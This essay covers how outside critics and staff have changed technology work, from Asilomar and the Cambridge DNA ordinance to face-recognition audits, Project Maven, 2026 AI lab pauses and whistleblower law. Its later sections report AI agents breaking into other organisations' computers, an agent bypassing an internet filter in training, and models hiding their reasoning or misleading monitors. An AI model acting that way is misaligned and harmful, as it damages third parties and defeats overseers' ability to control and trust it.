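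The new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. Full federal guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, bacteria at the EK2 level had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 would survive if someone spilled it. Laboratories therefore needed physical barriers too. The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

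The agency did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The danger was evidently smaller than many had feared, but nobody knew that in 1974, and Fredrickson reasonably wants people to judge the conference by what its participants knew. They gave up a few experiments for seven months to guard against an epidemic, which was worthwhile even if an epidemic was very unlikely.

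### What the scientists left off the agenda

The organisers invited people to Asilomar to discuss safety, but left out biological weapons, the genetic modification of human beings, and the effects of releasing modified plants. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". The conference's statement did not answer the objection that scientists should never alter human embryos.

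Berg's defence is that these possibilities were still far off, while the experiments were about to start. Twenty-five years later, some of the original participants returned to Asilomar to meet with historians, ethicists and officials. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports their consensus that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to questions of safety. This is plausible, because people who disagree about what a technology should be used for can still agree on safety precautions.

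However, some of the questions left out were already pressing. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the patent application had become public in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Berg has since attributed the public's trust partly to scientists acting against their own interests, so the public had good reason to want to know about the application.

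On the third morning of the conference, organisers handed out an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, asked for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision. The signatories were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

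### The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts

When Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings before overflowing audiences. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 on July 7 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to create a review board.

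According to the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected the idea of a board of proponents, opponents and neutral citizens. He instead chose residents with no experience of biological research. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon manufacturer, and a nun who worked as a nurse, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

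Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's amendment failed and that the council passed the new rules 9–0 on February 7, 1977, with the mayor voting in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set rules that the scientists at Asilomar had not. It covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those at companies that took no federal money. It banned work that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one community member who had no connection with the institution and was approved by the city's health board. A new city committee had to develop a way for laboratory staff to report violations to it. The National Library of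 Medicine's history is therefore mistaken in saying that none of the legal controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law.

Outside objections changed the work here because the people making them could pass a law. The change was much milder than scientists might have feared from the July vote. Residents with no stake in the research and no prior knowledge of it spent 100 hours on the question and mostly accepted the scientists' view of the danger. This is evidence that a public with the power to stop research that frightens it will not always do so, though Cambridge is a university city and may be unusually friendly to research.

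### Face-analysis companies after a public audit

Critics without legal power can sometimes get a product changed by measuring its faults. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit covered software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then tested the same companies again, along with Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

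| Company | In the original audit | In the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

*Actionable Auditing* reports that all three companies named in the original audit released new versions of their products within seven months, and that their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates about as high as the named companies had at first.

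The timing and the comparison both suggest that the audit made a difference. If every company had been improving anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. But the original audit didn't test those two, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, which differed in other ways besides whether the audit had named them. The companies in the first audit had more reason to prepare for that particular set of photographs, so their software may have improved less on other faces.

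Companies could satisfy this objection without giving up any product. Accurate products are easier to sell, and engineers had an error rate to reduce. Amazon instead disputed the findings, as Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* recounts.

Critics who wanted police to stop using face recognition waited longer. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general face-recognition business. Within days Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but it had been public for more than a year, so the protests better explain why three competitors acted in the same week. In 2022 Microsoft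 went further and said it would retire the feature that guessed gender. The feature's error rate had become very low by then, but inaccuracy had never been the only objection to it.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's experience shows how long a change can last after the pressure for it fades. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google said its software only flagged images for human review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", as the New York Times reported in *‘The Business of War’* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). About a dozen reportedly resigned.

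The protesters worked for Google, but outside academics supported them and newspapers covered the dispute closely. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the next year. According to Gizmodo, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Protest and the bad publicity it caused almost certainly explain the decision, since there had been no accident, court ruling or technical failure.

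A week later, in *AI at Google*, Sundar Pichai (2018) published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. He also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as training and cybersecurity. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

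The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors after Google withdrew. By December 2022 Google was sharing a new military cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That July the Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

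Google's pledge had lasted less than seven years. The company's reasons for dropping it may have been sincere, because the war in Ukraine had made many people more sympathetic to military technology. But employees who objected to building weapons hadn't made an exception for wartime. Google could also drop the pledge without anyone's permission, whereas Cambridge's scientists could not have repealed the ordinance themselves.

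### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Famous cases may give the wrong idea of why organisations usually stop work on AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why AI systems are abandoned. They drew up a list of possible reasons in six categories from about 160 academic papers, news articles and other sources, then applied it to two sets of cases.

The larger set came from AIAAIC, a public database to which people report incidents and controversies involving AI. Of its 2,109 entries, Chappidi and Singh identified 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system between 2016 and 2025. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Chappidi and Singh combine these 17 cases in their totals. Counting only the 12 projects that organisations really abandoned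 gives a clearer comparison:

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected, staff or others | 45 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 11 |
| Priorities and politics within the organisation | 10 | 8 |
| Money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

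A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. The database figures used here come from the paper's table and differ slightly from those in its text. The largest difference is for organisational reasons, for which the text gives three cases.

The two sets differ so much largely because of how Chappidi and Singh found them. People add a system to a database of controversies because somebody complained about it, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when organisations abandoned them. A project that fails for lack of data rarely makes the news. The survey includes some of these projects, but 12 cases from volunteers can't show how common each reason is. The database also relies on public reports, which may miss a company's budget problems.

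Critics should be cautious about taking credit when a company withdraws a system after a scandal, because the public may not know that the system was also expensive or worked badly. Critics can also appeal to a company's financial interests. A company that ignores a moral argument against a surveillance tool may consider an estimate of what lawsuits over it would cost.

Most of the people surveyed said that their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. In five cases, they thought their organisation should have stopped, but none of them cited an ethical reason. They mentioned poor performance, limited resources and, in one case, a client who favoured an AI product despite a warning that it would make things up. If a harmful project also performs poorly, an engineer who wants to stop it may therefore do better to show that it doesn't work than to object on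 ethical grounds.

Organisations also revive some abandoned systems. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases in which the organisation had only paused a system or moved it elsewhere, as when Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran them in Pittsburgh. Many of the surveyed practitioners expected their organisations to return to dropped projects when more time or staff became available.

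### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including leading AI researchers, but no frontier laboratory announced that it would comply. Three years later OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their own models broke into other organisations' computers.

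OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework.

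At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September OpenAI stopped more of its work. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traces this to an agent that got around a filter during a training run on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The accounts differ on which incident led to the pause, but in both OpenAI was reacting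 to its agents' behavior.

Internal tests seem to have led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company did so because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI was probably giving up revenue, since a rival might have released a better model in the meantime, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than a statement would be.

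Outside critics probably had some influence. They had warned for years that AI agents might escape their developers' control, and a company that had never heard this might have treated the break-ins as ordinary security bugs. Public attention also made it harder to carry on as before. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, which was too late to explain the August pause but could have affected the later decisions. Still, the critics' arguments were much the same in 2023 as in 2026, and the laboratories changed their conduct only after the incidents, which suggests that the arguments alone were not enough.

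Relying on laboratories to pause has a serious weakness if they wait for an incident, because the critics' worst prediction is a disaster from which people can't recover. The biologists of 1974 stopped before there was any incident. The companies that paused in 2026 meant to resume once they had better safeguards, so their pauses mostly address the objection that laboratories don't contain their agents well enough, not the objection that nobody should build such systems however well they are contained.

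### Amodei's essay and embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, ANI, September 2026). Employees of several laboratories also wrote a letter on pacing.

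Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The industry has less need for a common pace if each company can be trusted to delay its own dangerous models. But Amodei wanted coordination because a company that delays alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

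Embedded evaluators are the easiest of his proposals to adopt, because a company can accept them without slowing down. Evaluators who work there every day could notice a skipped test that an annual audit would miss. Their usefulness depends on who chooses them, whether they can publish what they find, and whether the company can remove them. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance addressed part of this problem by requiring the city's health board to approve the outside member of each safety committee. A laboratory that selects its own evaluators could similarly let someone else approve them.

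Asilomar gives some reason to hope that competitors can agree on a common pace. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, whereas biologists had to persuade laboratories all over the world. But Berg thought in 2004 that a conference like Asilomar would fail on issues in which people had strong economic interests, and Cobb likewise argues that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked being beaten to a discovery, while an AI company that waits may disappoint investors who have given it tens of billions of dollars.

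Laws could reduce this problem by applying to every company, including one whose chief executive saw no need to slow down. The delay Anthropic announced in November was voluntary, but Amodei has also asked Congress to require companies to wait before using their latest models to train new ones. The wait he proposed is at least four times as long as OpenAI's pause in August.

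## Staff who share the objection

The people building a technology often disagree about it, and some may share outsiders' objections. Those who do can argue inside the organisation, sign a letter, resign, or go to a regulator or the press. In the summer of 1945, scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory argued and petitioned through official channels, and the surviving files show how far their documents got.

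### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of officials and advisers under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, told its scientists about this conclusion. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, replied with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated June 11, in which they described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

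The Franck Report expected the Soviet Union to repeat the American work within a few years, so secrecy wouldn't protect the United States for long. It argued that only an international agreement could, and that other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, it added an argument that someone who cared only about American power could accept. An arms race would begin in earnest once the bomb became public, so the United States should build a large stockpile before revealing it.

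Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck presented it to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. This was unfair, because they had mentioned saving American lives and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh it. It is unclear whether Stimson ever saw the report.

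Compton also sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a panel that advised the Interim Committee. On June 16 the four told the committee that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb, but they rejected the objections, saying they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group who had helped start the bomb project, then drafted *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. He wrote that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. Joseph Rotblat had left the project for a similar reason.

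Howard Gest signed a version of the petition at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later counted the signatures held in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reported 67 on the final Chicago version, though another transcription lists 70. He found another 67 on the Oak Ridge version, whose signers asked for a demonstration first, and 18 on an earlier draft. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition.

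Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he gave the petition to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. In a 1946 memorandum, an army captain explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the president was abroad. He also cited the panel of four as a way for the scientists to have expressed their views, but it was little use to a scientist who disagreed with the panel.

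Nichols told Groves that the scientists generally supported the plans for using the bomb, and cited a poll at the Chicago laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who each put a number in an envelope. Ptak, a bookseller who has written about the poll, says that 150 of the 250 people asked took part. Fifteen percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 46 percent wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by another chance for it to surrender, and 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States.

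Nichols later added 15 and 46 and wrote that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest cites a magazine that added 46 and 26 and reported that 72 percent favoured a demonstration. The largest group of voters, the 46 percent, could be counted either way because the option they chose didn't make clear whether a "military demonstration" would kill people.

Truman might have gone ahead with the bombing even if he had read Szilard's petition. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, dissented from the Interim Committee's advice and told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary, but the plans didn't change. Szilard said he hadn't expected to change events; he wanted the scientists who objected to go on record.

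After the war, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves's office had it classified as secret again. An officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government released the petition in 1958. Franck's group was able to publish a censored version of its report in May 1946 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal the group's members had helped to found.

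Two government lists classify the people who signed Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who has published the petition with their names, concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. He may be right, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book about nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general account of who doubts a technology. Engineers who build a system are often uncertain how well it will work, because they know about its awkward test results and the assumptions behind it. Managers and users who are committed to the system but don't build it mostly see finished results, and trust it more. Critics of the system and supporters of rival ones also doubt it. MacKenzie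 called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work starts high, dips and rises again.

Applied to AI, this hypothesis predicts that people who train and test models will be less certain about them than the executives who sell them or the officials who buy them. It doesn't predict that the researchers will be more afraid, since an outside critic can be certain that a model is dangerous while an engineer is unsure. A good test would therefore measure both confidence and worry among people at each distance from the technology.

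O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues say in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026) that their survey supports this idea. They carried it out in June and July 2024, well before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers. Of these, 7,595 started the survey (7.6 percent, the published response rate), but only 5,318 finished it (about 5.3 percent). The analysis covers 4,260 of them. About 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

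Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. This difference neither confirms nor refutes MacKenzie's hypothesis, because the public includes keen users, critics and people who have hardly thought about AI. The survey would have been a better test if it had also included executives, investors and officials.

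A survey by Bao and others fits the hypothesis somewhat better. It drew answers from 2,352 AI scientists, a response rate of about 8 percent, and classed 41 percent of them as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 percent of the public were ambivalent. But someone can be ambivalent without being uncertain, if they are quite sure that a technology will do both great good and great harm.

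### Academics and company researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI under human control.

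The low response rate probably doesn't explain why so few researchers rank extinction as their top concern. If those who do were twice as likely as others to answer, their true share would be about 1.7 percent, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6 percent.

Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 15 percent of the people they invited took part, and the median answer was 5 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name a single worry. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of such an outcome may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had a special ability to predict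 the future. That is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the danger, but the answers still show that many researchers take the danger seriously.

Fifty-one percent of the researchers said artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Few of the practitioners who left responsibility with users would have agreed.

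Academics and company researchers gave similar answers to several questions. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work. But company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This counts slightly against the certainty trough if company researchers are the people closest to the technology, but they may not be. A company researcher could be adapting someone else's model for an insurance firm while an academic designs new training methods. O'Donovan and colleagues give no separate figures for frontier laboratories, so their survey can't show what staff there thought, even in 2024.

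### Arguing inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report on staff concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some of the companies' unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

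Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several thought executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks and feared they would choose profits over safety.

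MacKenzie would predict these last complaints, since executives are a step further from the work. But the evidence is weak, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at each company or had seen the tests themselves. Two dozen people can show that serious concern exists, but not that most of their colleagues share it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases even when that was expensive. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. That delay at least partly addresses the concerns of employees who want to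 stop training, because it affected what the company built as well as what it sold. Neither company addressed the charge that executives are out of touch in its reported reply.

An employee who objects internally keeps her salary and her access to test results, and can correct a mistake before anyone outside hears of it. She also depends on someone with authority to listen, as ethics staff at technology companies do. She may be most likely to persuade them soon after an incident, when her warning no longer sounds hypothetical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had changed how laboratories thought about scaling safely, and who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

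Researchers know little about how such arguments usually end. In *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’*, Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) searched for research on ethics inside AI organisations and found only 17 relevant papers, most of them about what companies should do rather than conflicts with staff. Ryan and colleagues recommend that companies appoint an ombudsman and that employees have an outside organisation they can trust. An ombudsman would help most if she could take a complaint to the board without asking the manager it concerned, whereas Szilard's petition had to pass through Nichols and Groves, who opposed it.

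### The right to warn and OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who leaves a company may still be unable to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever disparaging the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

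Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement terms. He later said he had expected to give up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. OpenAI told former employees it would release them from the non-disparagement terms and not take back their vested equity.

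The terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them. A former employee deciding whether to describe a safety problem would have to weigh a possible benefit to the public against most of her savings. Outsiders would also have trouble interpreting her silence, because it could mean that she had nothing to report or that she couldn't afford to report it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

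- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff criticise the company publicly while protecting trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

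The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because a worried employee may be wrong, and the details of how a model bypassed its safeguards could help someone else do the same. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on an outside body to receive secrets and judge the danger. Without one, an employee whose managers ignore her has to choose between staying silent and going to a journalist.

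All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. This protected them but kept the public from judging what they knew. Signing by name is more persuasive but riskier, unless so many colleagues sign that the company can't easily punish them. Google, for example, would have had trouble replacing everyone who signed the letter against Project Maven.

In July 2026 employees of several laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing in September. The letter may have helped persuade them, but the break-ins by their own models that summer may also have done so.

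### Resignations

Two resignations in one week of February 2026 drew attention to staff concerns. An Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and an OpenAI researcher left citing ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted that several xAI employees also announced departures that week. People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures shouldn't count as protests unless the employees said they were.

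Counts of resignations also don't show how many staff share the objection. In June 2025 Axios counted at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language report. Ten is a small fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, but others may have left for the same reason without saying so, and people who stayed may be just as worried.

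An employee who resigns loses her salary, any unvested equity, her access to new evidence, and her say in internal arguments. Suppose that five of the 20 researchers on a team think the company shouldn't train its next model. If three of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are happy to train it, the share of doubters falls from a quarter to a tenth. The departures may still help if they alert the public or make it harder for the company to recruit, but only if people learn the reasons for them. Rotblat's colleagues did not learn why he left.

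Some employees leave for a competitor. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Changing companies makes sense for someone who thinks their employer is careless and a competitor is better, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody should build the technology yet.

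A resignation can also be widely reported without changing what officials think. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, and nothing else would matter if it pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon could describe from experience how his company worked, but not what China would do, which was Bessent's concern.

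### Whistleblower law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier laboratories who report their concerns. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company can't punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

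The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They have to update the person who made a report every month, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. These requirements make it harder for a manager to file a warning away, as Stimson's assistant did, but they can't force the directors to act on it.

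European law covers more kinds of worker. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the directive only protects people who report a breach of the law, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use European rules against an American employer.

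In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor about violations of federal law or about a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure broke no law. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make staff waive these rights. The bill would answer the main legal complaint in the right-to-warn letter, but it wouldn't protect someone who went straight to the press.

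Companies also have some duties to report incidents themselves, but an employee may know about a danger before there is any incident to report.

### Disclosures that remain unprotected

Suppose an engineer at a Californian laboratory discovers that an unreleased model is giving false explanations of its reasoning. SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If she works on making training faster, she probably isn't covered, even if she is the only person who has noticed. A contractor wouldn't be covered either.

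If she does work on safety, she still needs reasonable cause to think that the model poses a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law describes. Test results showing that the model tried to escape its developer's control to attack a power grid might be enough, but a general belief that executives are out of touch would not be. Unfair treatment of some job applicants by a model would usually fall outside this part of SB 53 too. California's older whistleblower law might help her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking some other law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

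Anthropic's staff gained another possible protection when its shares began trading in November 2026. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to their supervisors or the government. An engineer could use it if Anthropic had told investors that a safeguard worked when its own tests showed otherwise. It would be less useful for reporting a general concern that AI might be catastrophic, because the company had already listed "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

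An engineer who gives the test results to a journalist takes the greatest risk. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and the company could dismiss her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but that immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters. These risks help explain why Axios's sources stayed anonymous.

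## What companies disclose about risks, and when

If a company publishes what it knows about risks, its engineers don't have to risk their jobs by calling a journalist. A company may do so to earn trust, to obey a law, or because it expects the news to leak and wants to give its own account first. It may also want its rivals to follow the same rules. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that when OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misbehaving models in September 2026, it said it hoped this would be a first step toward industry standards.

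Disclosure can also expose a company to legal and financial risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve relevant documents, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. States often make such requests before they investigate or sue. OpenAI's executives were also preparing for a possible stock market listing, and investors may pay less for a company that has lost control of its software.

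Rivals and critics can also use a company's disclosure. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report on Hugging Face, then listed how its own incidents differed. The differences were real, and most made Anthropic look better.

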